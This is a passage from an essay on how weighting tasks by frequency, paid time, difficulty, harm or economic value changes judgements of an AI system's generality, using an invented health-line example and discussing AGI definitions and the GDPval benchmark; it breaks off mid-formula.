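# How rare, high-stakes and long-tail tasks should count when judging whether an AI system is general

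## What it means to weight tasks, with a worked example

An AI system is general to the extent that it does well across a wide range of tasks. A chess program that plays better than any person but does nothing else is narrow. A chatbot that drafts letters, explains a contract and repairs faulty code is more general, and researchers call a system that would match people across most or all of what people can do artificial general intelligence (AGI). Companies, researchers and forecasters define AGI differently, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that people who apply different definitions can reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

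Part of that disagreement concerns how much each task counts. Tasks differ in how often they come up and in what happens when someone does them badly. A telephone health adviser writes routine letters all day but only occasionally speaks to a suicidal caller. A system that writes flawless letters and mishandles the suicidal caller looks very general to an evaluator who counts requests, but much less general to one who counts harm. Both evaluators have calculated correctly, but they reach different results because they weight the tasks differently.

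### Terms and formula

A *kind of task* is a class of similar tasks, such as "questions about unusual drugs", that an evaluator treats as one entry when adding up scores. A *battery* is the set of tasks the evaluator uses to test a system. The system's *success rate* on a kind of task is the share of attempts it completes to the required standard. The *task weight* is the share of the total score that a kind of task carries, so the weights add up to 1. A *pass mark* is the success rate a system must reach, on one kind of task or overall, to count as competent.

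*Assessed breadth* is then the weighted average of the success rates. With s₁ for the success rate on the first kind of task, w₁ for its weight, and so on through n kinds:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, or for short, S = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, writes the usual measure of average performance in AI evaluation as a weighted sum, multiplying the expected result on each task by a probability p and adding up the products. The weights need not match how often tasks occur, although calling them probabilities suggests that they should. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, weight environments by their simplicity. In *AI Evaluation* (2014), Hernández-Orallo writes that the set of tasks and its distribution p "configure what we are measuring", so an evaluator who changes p measures something else, even if the system's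 answers stay the same.

A plain average is also a weighting, with every weight set to 1/n. Anyone who reports the mean of ten test scores has chosen to count each test as a tenth of the total. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) instead gives unequal weights to ten ability domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard map of human cognitive abilities. Reasoning gets 14%, mathematics 13% and processing speed only 6%. The weights are based partly on how closely each ability correlates with general ability in human test results and partly on which abilities act as bottlenecks for the rest. The percentages are illustrative, and other research teams could defend different ones, but equal weights of 10% would also need a defence.

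An evaluator can also weight tasks unintentionally. If a battery has 300 questions about letters and 30 about diagnoses, averaging over questions gives letters ten times the weight of diagnoses. The mix of questions within a task also affects its success rate. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes a task from the distribution of instances that an evaluator draws from it. An 80% success rate on drug questions applies to the mix that was tested, and it would fall if a larger share of the questions were hard.

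### A telephone health-advice service

Suppose a telephone health-advice service wants to hand its work to one of two AI systems, X and Y. The work consists of five kinds of task. All the numbers below are invented.

| Kind of task | Cases per 1,000 | Minutes per case | Difficulty (1 to 5) | Harm per failure | X succeeds | Y succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 600 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 99% | 95% |
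| Common complaints | 330 | 15 | 2 | 5 | 95% | 85% |
| Unusual drug questions | 60 | 20 | 3 | 50 | 80% | 80% |
| Rare diagnoses | 8 | 120 | 5 | 500 | 30% | 70% |
| Suicidal callers | 2 | 60 | 4 | 5,000 | 50% | 95% |

In the table, one botched letter counts as one unit of harm, and one failure with a suicidal caller counts as 5,000. Filling in that column requires moral as well as medical judgement.

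Take weighting by frequency first. Letters are 600 of every 1,000 cases, so their weight is 0.600; suicidal callers get 0.002. For system X:

S = (0.600 × 99) + (0.330 × 95) + (0.060 × 80) + (0.008 × 30) + (0.002 × 50)

S = 59.40 + 31.35 + 4.80 + 0.24 + 0.10 = 95.89

The same sum for Y comes to 90.60, so X leads by a little over five points. Failing half of the suicidal callers lowers X's score by one tenth of a point.

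The other weightings keep the same success rates and change only the weights. Weighting by paid time multiplies each task's number of cases by its minutes per case, then divides by the total. Per 1,000 cases, letters take 6,000 of the 13,230 minutes and suicidal callers take 120. If everyone earns the same wage, weighting by time gives the same result as weighting by pay. Equal weighting gives each kind of task a fifth of the weight. Weighting by difficulty divides each task's rating by 15, the sum of the ratings. The last weighting multiplies each task's number of cases by the harm per failure, then divides by the sum of those products.

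| Weighting | Letters | Common complaints | Drug questions | Rare diagnoses | Suicidal callers | Score of X | Score of Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 60.0% | 33.0% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 95.9 | 90.6 | X |
| Paid time | 45.4% | 37.4% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 0.9% | 90.3 | 88.1 | X |
| Equal | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 70.8 | 85.0 | Y |
| Difficulty | 6.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 58.6 | 82.3 | Y |
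| Frequency × harm | 3.1% | 8.6% | 15.6% | 20.8% | 51.9% | 55.9 | 86.6 | Y |

X scores higher when tasks are weighted by frequency or paid time, and Y scores higher by at least 14 points under the other three weightings. X's score also depends more on the weighting, dropping by 40 points from the top row to the bottom one, while Y's stays between 82 and 91.

Subtracting X's score from Y's shows why the ranking reverses. Y's lead equals 40 times the weight on rare diagnoses, plus 45 times the weight on suicidal callers, minus 4 times the weight on letters, minus 10 times the weight on common complaints. Drug questions cancel out because both systems succeed on 80% of them. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two systems only if each is better than the other at something, and this example is deliberately lopsided in that respect.

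In 1,000 cases, X fails about 41 times and Y about 94 times, so a manager who counts complaints would pick X. But X's failures add up to about 8,490 units of harm, and Y's to about 2,580. One mishandled call from a suicidal person accounts for 5,000 of X's total.

### "Most", "all" and "a wide range of" tasks

People who define AGI seldom give weights. They write "most tasks" or "a wide range of tasks", and the reader has to guess how to count the tasks. The health service example shows how much the result depends on the method of counting. Suppose the human professional a system has to beat succeeds on 90% of the tasks of each kind. X then beats the professional at letters and common complaints, which are two of the five kinds of task but make up 93% of cases and 83% of paid hours. Y beats the professional at letters and with suicidal callers, which are also two of the five kinds but make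 up 60% of cases and 46% of paid hours.

Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) is probably the most careful of the well-known schemes. It rates systems on performance and generality. Performance runs from "emerging" (about the level of an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) up to "superhuman". Generality is either narrow or general, and a general system handles a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. A "Competent AGI" must reach the 50th percentile on "most cognitive tasks". This definition sets one threshold for performance on each task and another for the share of tasks, but gives a number only for the first. X and Y both qualify in their small domain if "most" means most cases, but neither does if it means most kinds of task.

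Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong in the set, what proportion a system must master, and whether some tasks are compulsory. They expect the proportion to be very high but "probably" not 100%, since individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. This is a fair reason not to require perfection, but it is less clear that it tells us which failures to forgive. They write that to show a system is *not* an AGI at some level, one need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Yet they also count a system as general for practical purposes if it passes the majority of a regularly renewed battery of tasks, because the failures nobody has yet found are at some point "so specialized or atypical as to be practically irrelevant". But a task can be atypical without being irrelevant, as with suicidal callers, who are 2 cases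 in 1,000 and about as atypical as anything the service handles.

Others have objected to treating generality as a yes-or-no property. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five levels of generality instead, based on the number and diversity of tasks a system has mastered. That seems an improvement, but task weights matter more on a finer scale, because someone has to decide whether a system is at the third level or the fourth.

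Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), does not give a system an overall score. It sorts cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and social cognition, and compares the system with the human distribution on each one separately. A system below the human median on even one faculty shows, in the paper's terms, significant weaknesses. The median works more like a *minimum standard* than a weight, because success on other faculties cannot make up for falling below it. Within each faculty, evaluators still have to decide how to weight the tasks they combine into one score. Burnell and colleagues say that there are many ways to do this, the simplest being to aggregate the metrics from each task. A respectable average for social cognition might well hide poor performance with suicidal callers.

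OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Economically valuable" might be a filter that determines which work counts at all, or a weight that determines how much each piece counts. If it is a weight, and value is measured in paid hours, X outperforms humans at most of the service's work and Y does not, although Y is the system that can be trusted with a caller in danger. Nilsson suggested in 2005 that progress toward human-level AI be measured by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart's *Unsocial Intelligence*, 2024). This has the same ambiguity, because it could mean a fraction of job titles or of workers, and a title with a million holders counts for far more in a count of workers. OpenAI has not sharpened its wording since 2018. *Our principles*,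 by its chief executive, Altman (2026), restates the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

The most exact of these definitions comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which asked a panel of experts and practised forecasters about an AI system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in *every* primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because it must pass in every occupation, strong performance in accounting cannot make up for weak performance in nursing. Within an occupation, however, the definition doesn't specify how to count tasks. Suppose the health line is one occupation, and its 90th-percentile worker succeeds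 on 90% of each kind of task. X clears the bar if tasks are counted as cases (93%), but misses it if they are counted as hours (83%) or kinds (40%). Counting by cases would also let a system fail every drug question, every rare diagnosis and every suicidal caller and still pass, since together they make up only 7% of cases.

A footnote in the same post instead describes AGI as exceeding top human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses AGI for systems that automate "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level". Neither phrase has a unit either. The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Each panellist had to choose the missing weights privately, so some of the spread in their dates may reflect different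 ideas of what the 90% is a share of.

Aguilera Briones calls such gaps hidden parameters: which humans, at which tasks, and under what conditions. Weights belong on the list too. To see how much the parameters matter, Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definitions. The claim held only under the family that measures task performance. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the result is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the smaller health service example.

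Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that even a careful author could not fill in the blanks neutrally. They argue that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so anyone who defines it has to judge which behaviour is worth having. They point out that Morris and colleagues set out to supply a shared vocabulary but took positions on what people value, for instance by not requiring physical tasks. In the terms used here, leaving a task out means giving it a weight of zero. I find no way to write a formula for S that avoids such judgments, but this does not mean that every set of weights is equally defensible.

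### A formula with a place for value

François Chollet's definition of intelligence differs from the others in having an explicit term for what each task is worth. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill alone, because a developer can buy skill at a given task with enough training data. He measures how efficiently a system acquires skill instead. With some of the notation simplified, his formula is:

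I = average, over the tasks in scope, of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

The fraction at the end measures efficiency. P is what the system already knew about the task, E is the relevant experience it gains in training, and GD, the generalisation difficulty, is how far the solution has to depart from the simplest one that worked in training. The sum runs over the training sequences C that bring the system up to the required skill, θ, with each term multiplied by the probability of its sequence. Chollet describes θ as a subjective threshold above which a system has solved the task, and ω is the value of reaching it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the product ω · θ stands for the "subjective value" that the evaluator places on sufficient skill at the task.

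The formula includes weights, but with two complications. The first is that ω both expresses how important a task is and puts scores from different tasks on a common scale. A large ω could therefore mean that a task matters a lot or only that its scoring function produces small numbers. In S = Σ wᵢsᵢ, the success rates are all percentages already, so the weights only have to express importance.

The other complication affects rare tasks more directly. Chollet defines a system's scope as the tasks of non-zero value that it can learn up to the threshold. An average over that scope leaves out any task the system cannot learn, whereas an average over a fixed set of tasks would count it as a zero. He therefore asks that comparisons use a scope which all the systems share. This is reasonable for comparing how fast systems learn. But if X could never learn to handle suicidal callers, those calls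 would be left out of its comparison with Y, and an evaluator interested in breadth would need to report the scope separately.

Chollet's one piece of guidance on the size of ω is that someone evaluating human-like intelligence would place high value on tasks relevant to people and none on tasks irrelevant to human experience. Routine letters and suicidal callers are both relevant to people, so whoever applies the formula still has to choose whether the callers get 0.2% of the total or 52%.

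## Weighting tasks by how often they occur

Frequency weighting gives each kind of task a weight equal to its share of the cases the system will encounter. If 3% of the questions at a library's enquiry desk concern copyright, copyright questions get 3% of the weight. The weights in S = Σ wᵢsᵢ are then probabilities, and S is the chance of success on the next enquiry. A system that scores 92% should therefore handle about 92 of the next 100 enquiries drawn at random.

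The library can test this score by running the system for a month and counting how many enquiries it handles. If it handles only 85 in 100, either the mix of enquiries or the success rates differed from what the library assumed, and the staff can check each against the records. Nobody can test in this way whether reasoning should make up 14% of a score.

To rank systems across a wide enough set of possible tasks, an evaluator has to give some tasks more weight than others. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, cites the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which imply that no method beats any other on average if every possible output of a problem is equally likely. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments, whereas frequency weighting favours common tasks.

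Some evidence also suggests that tests chosen for other reasons predict everyday performance poorly. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared language models on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and on LMArena, which ranks models by users' preferences. The models that did better on the puzzles were not necessarily the ones users preferred. Preference is only a rough measure of success, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

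### Sampling situations as well as people

The idea is older than AI evaluation. In the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik complained that his colleagues took care in sampling people but hardly any in sampling situations. His *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956) reviews studies of whether people can judge intelligence from appearance. One used 63 judges but only 12 children, and another used 274 judges and also 12 children. Such a study can show how new judges would judge the same children, but it gives little evidence of how well anyone would judge a different child. Brunswik suspected that proper sampling might matter more for situations than for people, because people resemble one another more than situations do.

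Brunswik's remedy, *representative design*, was to draw situations at random from the environment a person lives in. In a 1944 study, a recorder stopped a student at intervals in her daily routine, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. Brunswik collected 174 situations and analysed 93 of them. The objects' sizes spanned about five powers of ten, and her estimates correlated with the true sizes at about 0.99 (on a logarithmic scale). Because the objects came from her ordinary life, he could generalise the result to it.

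The usual alternative was factorial design, in which the experimenter combines chosen levels of each variable. Brunswik describes an experiment on string-pulling in rats that crossed five variables at three levels each, giving 243 conditions with one rat in each. Every combination counts equally, even one a rat would hardly ever encounter.

Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe a problem that Brunswik conceded and that, in their view, nobody has solved. Random sampling needs a defined population, and it is unclear what the population of "situations" is. In Brunswik's study of size perception, the objects sampled were those a student happened to be looking at, so a student with other interests would have produced a different sample. An evaluator of AI has the same difficulty defining "the tasks a system would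 meet", because these depend on who uses the system and what they think it is for.

### Goertzel's formula

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, brought a similar idea into the theory of AI. Goertzel wanted a definition that suits people and practical AI systems, which combine some universality with specialisation to particular environments and goals. He called the result "pragmatic general intelligence" and restated it in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). Leaving out a term for the time-scale of each goal, it is:

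Π = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V(μ, g)

Here ν(μ) is the probability of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V is how well the system is expected to achieve the goal. The product ν · γ serves as the task weight w.

Legg and Hutter's weight is 2 to the power −K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment. An environment whose program is ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight, however often anyone encounters it. Goertzel replaces this with whatever distribution the evaluator supplies. It doesn't have to reflect observed frequencies, but they are the natural choice for a system that will be used in a known setting, and the 2010 paper describes how to estimate the quantities by observing a real system in a real environment. A second version divides achievement by the computing resources used, so a system scores higher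 if it reaches the same goals with less computation.

### Where the frequencies come from

For paid work in the United States, the obvious source of data on task frequency is O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations. It lists the tasks in each occupation, with survey ratings of their relevance, importance and frequency. Relevance is the share of respondents who say the task is part of their job. Importance is rated from 1 to 5, and frequency on a seven-step scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more".

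The frequency step numbers are not proportional to how often tasks occur. In a working year of about 2,000 hours, someone does an hourly task about 2,000 times and a yearly task once. An evaluator who used the step numbers as weights would give the hourly task seven times the weight of the yearly one instead of 2,000 times. This overweights rare tasks, which is a mistake if the score is meant as a forecast.

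Flight attendants show why O*NET asks about importance separately from frequency. Their listed duties include directing passengers out of a plane after an emergency landing, which an attendant could truthfully rate lowest for frequency and highest for importance. If an evaluator converts frequency into yearly counts and multiplies by importance, the evacuation still gets little weight, because the importance scale can raise a weight by a factor of five at most. The evacuation would get a weight of 5 (5 × 1), while an hourly task of the lowest importance would get 2,000 (1 × 2,000).

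Usage logs are the other main source of frequency weights. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, sorts samples of conversations by O*NET task, and an evaluator could weight each task by its share of conversations. Logs record what people did rather than what they recall, and they are quick to update. However, a task's share of conversations doesn't measure its share of work, because one conversation may replace a minute's work and another a day's.

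Where neither source fits, an organisation can use its own records. Dhami and colleagues describe a study in which 21 highway engineers judged the safety of 40 roads, presented as film strips, bar graphs or formulas. The researchers took most of the road characteristics, including how they vary and occur together, from highway department records. An evaluator could build test cases for an AI system the same way, matching the mix in the records without using anyone's private file.

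### Rare tasks almost vanish

The most obvious objection to weighting tasks by frequency is that rare tasks barely affect the score. A kind of task with weight w can change the score by at most 100 × w points. Suicidal callers make up 2 in 1,000 cases on the telephone health line, so how well a system handles them can change its score by at most a fifth of a point.

Defenders of frequency weighting can accept this. The score forecasts how many cases will go well, and a rare task adds few cases to that count. Rare tasks can also matter together even when no single one does. In a passage quoted by the Brunswik Society (2022), Brunswik claims that representative sampling has the merit of including the "occasional major failures" along with the favourable cases. An experimenter who picks only awkward cases or only easy ones gets a picture that is too gloomy or too cheerful.

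But a failure can be in the sample and still not show up in the summary figure. In Brunswik's own study, the student was occasionally wrong by a factor of three or four, but the correlation was about 0.99. As Brunswik himself noted, the objects varied so much in size that even large errors hardly affected it. Such errors are mostly harmless when someone is judging the size of things around a university, though they could be fatal when someone is judging a drug dose.

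To deal with this, Björkman suggested in 1969 that samples should be "biased towards those aspects which are considered important" for adaptation to the real world. Dhami and colleagues, who report the suggestion, thought that this and similar proposals diluted representative design. They have a point, because a score from a biased sample no longer predicts the result on the next random case. An evaluator can avoid the conflict by oversampling the important tasks to measure success rates, then weighting those rates by how often the tasks actually occur. That gives better information about rare tasks, but their weight in the total stays tiny. If the harm of a failure matters to the verdict, the evaluator has to account for it separately from the frequencies.

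### Usage logs favour the system people already use

People stop asking a system for things it does badly, which can raise its score when tasks are weighted by how often they appear in usage logs. Suppose a firm's staff have 1,000 tasks a week they would like to hand over to an assistant. It succeeds on 95% of the 900 routine tasks and 20% of the 100 hard ones, so it scores 87.5% on the full set. The staff soon learn what it does badly and stop bringing it nine tenths of the hard tasks. The log then holds 900 routine tasks and 10 hard ones, and the score weighted by the log is 94.2%, though the assistant has not improved.

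The same bias distorts comparisons between assistants. If an evaluator weights a rival assistant's scores by how often each task appears in this log, the rival gets almost no credit for doing well on tasks that people stopped bringing to the first assistant because it did them badly. The bias can also run the other way, since people may do easy tasks themselves and bring an assistant only the ones they are stuck on. The size and direction of the bias can't be determined from the log alone, because it doesn't record what people chose not to ask.

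The log is the right source for predicting how satisfied present users will be next week, but that is a much narrower question than whether a system is general. For broader questions, Brunswik's procedure suggests a better method. His recorder stopped the student at moments she had not chosen. An evaluator could likewise stop workers at random times and note what task they are doing, whether or not they would have given it to an AI system. This costs far more than reading a log, and it still misses tasks that nobody attempts because they have always been too difficult or expensive. O*NET also misses those tasks, along with unpaid work.

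### The same system in another place

Task frequencies vary between places and over time. Suppose a diagnostic system succeeds on 40% of malaria cases and 95% of other fevers (invented figures again). It scores 94.9% in a town where malaria causes 1 fever in 1,000, and 84% in a town where malaria causes 1 in 5. With a pass mark of 90%, the system counts as competent only in the first town, and it could lose that status if malaria spread there.

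Goertzel's definition measures intelligence relative to a distribution of environments and goals. Odd as it sounds, a system can therefore become less general without changing internally, because the distribution has changed. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) defends this approach by arguing that resources are limited, so any real general intelligence is inevitably somewhat biased toward certain goals and environments. On this view, it is a mistake to quote a score without naming the distribution, just as it is to quote a car's range without saying whether the road was flat.

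This is a good reply for anyone deciding where to use the system. If the developer publishes the success rate for each kind of task, the second town can weight those rates by its own task frequencies to get a forecast. The reply is less convincing as a defence of calling the system general. A person who calls a system general usually means that it would cope if the mix of tasks changed, and a score based on one mix doesn't show whether it would.

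### A forecast of usefulness is not a measure of range

An office might handle fifty kinds of task, with the five most common making up 90% of cases. System A always succeeds on those five and always fails on the rest. System B succeeds 85% of the time on every kind. If tasks are weighted by frequency, A scores 90% and B scores 85%. A is the better purchase if the office can pass the failures to a person at little cost. But it would be strange to call A more general, because it can do only a tenth of the kinds of task. And if the five common kinds fall to 60% of cases, A's score drops to 60% while B's stays at 85%.

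Hernández-Orallo warns of systems like A, which beat others on average by specialising in a subset of tasks without improving on the rest. He suggests defining a general agent as one with similar success over a wide range of tasks. He points out that even performance is not enough by itself, because a system that fails at every task also performs evenly.

Goertzel, too, separates range from average performance. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* defines "intellectual breadth" as the entropy of a system's successes, a measure of how evenly they are spread over goals and environments, and calls it "largely orthogonal" to how capable the system is. If four kinds of task are equally common and need the same computing effort, a system that always succeeds on one kind and always fails on the other three averages 25% and has a breadth of 0 bits. A system that succeeds a quarter of the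 time on each kind also averages 25%, but its breadth is 2 bits, the maximum for four kinds. Doubling its success rate on every kind doubles its average but leaves its breadth at 2 bits.

However, Goertzel's breadth formula also multiplies each success by the probability of the task, so with real frequencies it can give an evenly capable system a low score. If one kind of task makes up 97% of cases and the other three 1% each, a system equally good at all four has a breadth of only 0.24 bits. To reach 2 bits, its success rate on each rare kind would have to be 97 times its success rate on the common one. Separating breadth from average performance therefore helps only if the evaluator also measures breadth with a less lopsided distribution.

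Dhar and colleagues define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks. If that distribution reflects real frequencies, their definition weights tasks by how often they occur. But they also argue that the mean alone is not enough, since a system that fails only on trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only on the hardest. They ask evaluators for a "diverse and representative" sample of tasks. At the library desk these two aims conflict, because a representative sample of 100 enquiries contains about three on copyright, and a sample diverse enough to test the system's knowledge of copyright would need many more.

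## Weighting tasks by economic value

Weighting by frequency counts a two-minute enquiry and a two-week audit as one case each. Value weighting instead gives each kind of task a weight equal to its share of an economic total, such as hours worked or money paid. If audits account for 30% of an accountancy firm's wage bill, they get 30% of the weight.

Evaluators can measure a task's economic value in at least four ways. The simplest is to count the hours people spend on it. Multiplying those hours by the hourly wage gives what employers pay for the work. The market price is what customers pay for the result, which also covers equipment, materials and profit. The fourth measure is value added, which is the price minus whatever the seller bought from other firms to do the job. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added across an economy.

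These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose an office sells transcription and contract review, with these invented yearly figures:

| Measure of value | Transcription | Contract review | Weight of transcription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| Hours × wage | $20,000 | $15,000 | 57% |
| Market price | $25,000 | $40,000 | 38% |
| Value added | $22,000 | $32,000 | 41% |

A system that transcribes perfectly but cannot review contracts would score 91% if tasks are weighted by hours and 38% if they are weighted by price. Only weighting by hours can include unpaid work. A parent who nurses a sick child spends hours on it, but the care has no wage or price, and GDP leaves it out. GDP weights are also hard to apply, because national accounts report value added by industry, and an evaluator has to divide each industry's total among its tasks by some other rule, such as pay.

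Money is a useful measure because it puts unlike tasks on one scale. The evaluator doesn't have to decide how much a contract matters compared with a transcript, because buyers and employers have already made that comparison through what they pay for each. But what people spend depends on how much money they have, so a task that matters to rich people gets more weight than one that matters just as much to poor people.

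### How OpenAI built GDPval

The best-known test of AI systems on economically valuable work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Patwardhan and colleagues point out that adoption and growth figures lag behind what AI models can do, because new technologies can take years or decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did. They therefore tested models directly on samples of professional work.

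GDPval draws its tasks from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. It ranks the occupations in each sector by total pay, roughly the number of workers multiplied by the average salary, and selects the top five that are predominantly digital. The final list has 44 occupations rather than 45, and their workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

GDPval counted an occupation as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its weighted total. OpenAI's GPT-4o model labeled each of the occupation's tasks in O*NET as digital or not. Each task's weight was the average of its O*NET ratings for relevance, importance and frequency, after dividing each rating by its maximum. The flight attendant's evacuation, with top ratings for relevance and importance and the lowest for frequency, would get (1 + 1 + 1/7) / 3, or 0.71. An hourly chore with the top rating for relevance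 and the lowest for importance would get (1 + 1/5 + 1) / 3, or 0.73. Rare tasks therefore count for far more than they would in a tally of hours or pay, although this weighting only helps to decide which occupations enter the test.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and finished work such as a report or spreadsheet. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated a task's dollar value by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. They note that this probably understates the market cost, because they recruited unusually experienced people.

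The headline result is based on 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. Other professionals compared unlabeled work from a model and the human expert on each task. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins, or the share it wins or ties.

The 220 tasks range in value from $12.59 to $4,114.20, but each counts equally in that score. The quartiles in the paper imply that the cheaper half of the tasks holds at most about 17% of the total dollar value, yet it makes up half of the headline score. An occupation's total pay affects whether it is included but not how much it counts, since each included occupation contributes five tasks. Weighting tasks by dollar value would probably have lowered the 2025 scores, because models did best on tasks that take less than two hours and worse as tasks got longer.

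The selection gives many tasks a weight of zero. It excludes manual work, tasks that require communication between people, and even a sector that contributes 4.9% of GDP. A call from someone in crisis would be excluded whatever its economic value. Reviewers also checked that each task was representative of the occupation, so experts probably didn't submit emergencies they had met once in a career.

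Scores have risen quickly since then. In the 2025 paper, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three figures, including those for rival models, come from OpenAI. A score of 84.9% means that the model's work was at least as good as an expert's in that share of comparisons, not that the model could do 85% of paid work by value. OpenAI announced a newer flagship in September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra*, whose results tables include other tests of professional work but not GDPval.

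Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a variant called GDPval-AA. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the company has one AI model judge which of two others did a task better, then converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* put Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,866 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1,857, each with a margin of about 25 points, so the two are effectively tied. The comparisons include no human work, so the ratings don't measure whether either model matches a professional. They also can't be used to track progress over all of 2026, because Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored the scale in September.

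### Paying people to be ready

Hours and wages measure what it costs to have someone do a task, which can be far less than the loss if nobody does it. An airline captain might earn $50 for ten minutes spent dealing with an engine failure, the same as for ten minutes of level flight. For the same reason, suicidal callers received less than 1% of the weight in the health-advice example when tasks were weighted by paid time. In a related limitation, Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of how much money AI models could save leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which they say can be "disproportionately expensive in some domains".

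A defender of value weighting can reply that employers know about emergencies and pay for them. Suppose a fire crew spends 5% of its paid hours at fires, 15% on safety inspections and 80% on training and waiting. The town pays for the training and waiting so that the crew can respond to a fire. Adding those hours to the time at the scene raises the weight of fires from 5% to 85%. On-call allowances and lawyers' retainers also pay for readiness.

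Pay can give a rare task a large weight if the evaluator can tell how much of the pay is for readiness. This is much harder in an occupation with mixed duties. Part of an airline captain's salary is for the ability to handle an engine failure, but the airline spreads that part over every hour of flying. Multiplying hours by the wage therefore credits nearly all of it to routine flight, even though the total for the occupation may be about right. GDPval's dollar values have this problem too, since they use a single median wage for each occupation.

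Even counting the full pay for readiness would not capture the loss avoided, because pay depends both on what is at stake and on how many people are able and willing to do the job. If a town pays a fire crew $2 million a year and the crew prevents $20 million of damage, its pay is a tenth of the loss avoided. Weighting by hours × wage would give a volunteer crew no weight at all. An evaluator who wants to weight tasks by the loss avoided has to estimate that loss directly.

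### Which year's prices to use

Automation tends to make a task cheaper, which reduces its weight. Suppose a firm spends $60,000 a year on translation and $40,000 on negotiation. A new AI system can translate but not negotiate, so it scores 60%. Competition then pushes the cost of the same translation down to $3,000. Translation is now only 7% of the total, so the system's score falls to 7% even though it translates as well as before.

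Something similar happened to computers. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of US business income going to computers rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com era and has since fallen to 3.0%. Since the 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50-million-fold. Computers do far more than they did in 2000, but computing has become so cheap that its share of income has shrunk.

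An evaluator can avoid this effect by fixing prices at an earlier date, as statisticians do when they compare output across years. GDPval's dollar values use wages from May 2024, so the score measures how much of the work employers paid for in 2024 can now be done by a system. But as fixed prices age, they reflect current work less well. If tasks were weighted at the prices of 1800, when most people worked on the land, a set of modern farm machines would look fairly general, although it can do very little of what people do today.

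Current prices are useful for measuring how much a system can do of the work that people still pay for, but that set of work changes whenever a system succeeds. A claim that a system outperforms people at "most economically valuable work" therefore needs a date for the prices as well as a unit of value.

### When 5% of the work holds up the rest

A weighted average adds up the contributions of different tasks, which is inaccurate for much real work because the product needs all of its parts. Economists call a task a *weak link* if it limits the whole output because other tasks cannot replace it.

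Suppose a market-research report takes one person 100 hours, 95 on analysis and drafting and 5 on interviews. An AI system then does the analysis and drafting instantly. Each report still needs 5 hours of interviews, so the person can finish up to 20 reports in 100 hours instead of one, provided that customers want that many and the people who used to draft can interview. The system does 95% of the job as measured by the hours people spent before automation, but 0% as measured by the hours they spend now, which all go on interviews.

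Jones and Tonetti build this idea into a model of the whole economy. Their formula for output, without a term for general productivity and with a sum in place of their integral, is:

Y = [ Σ αᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ − 1))

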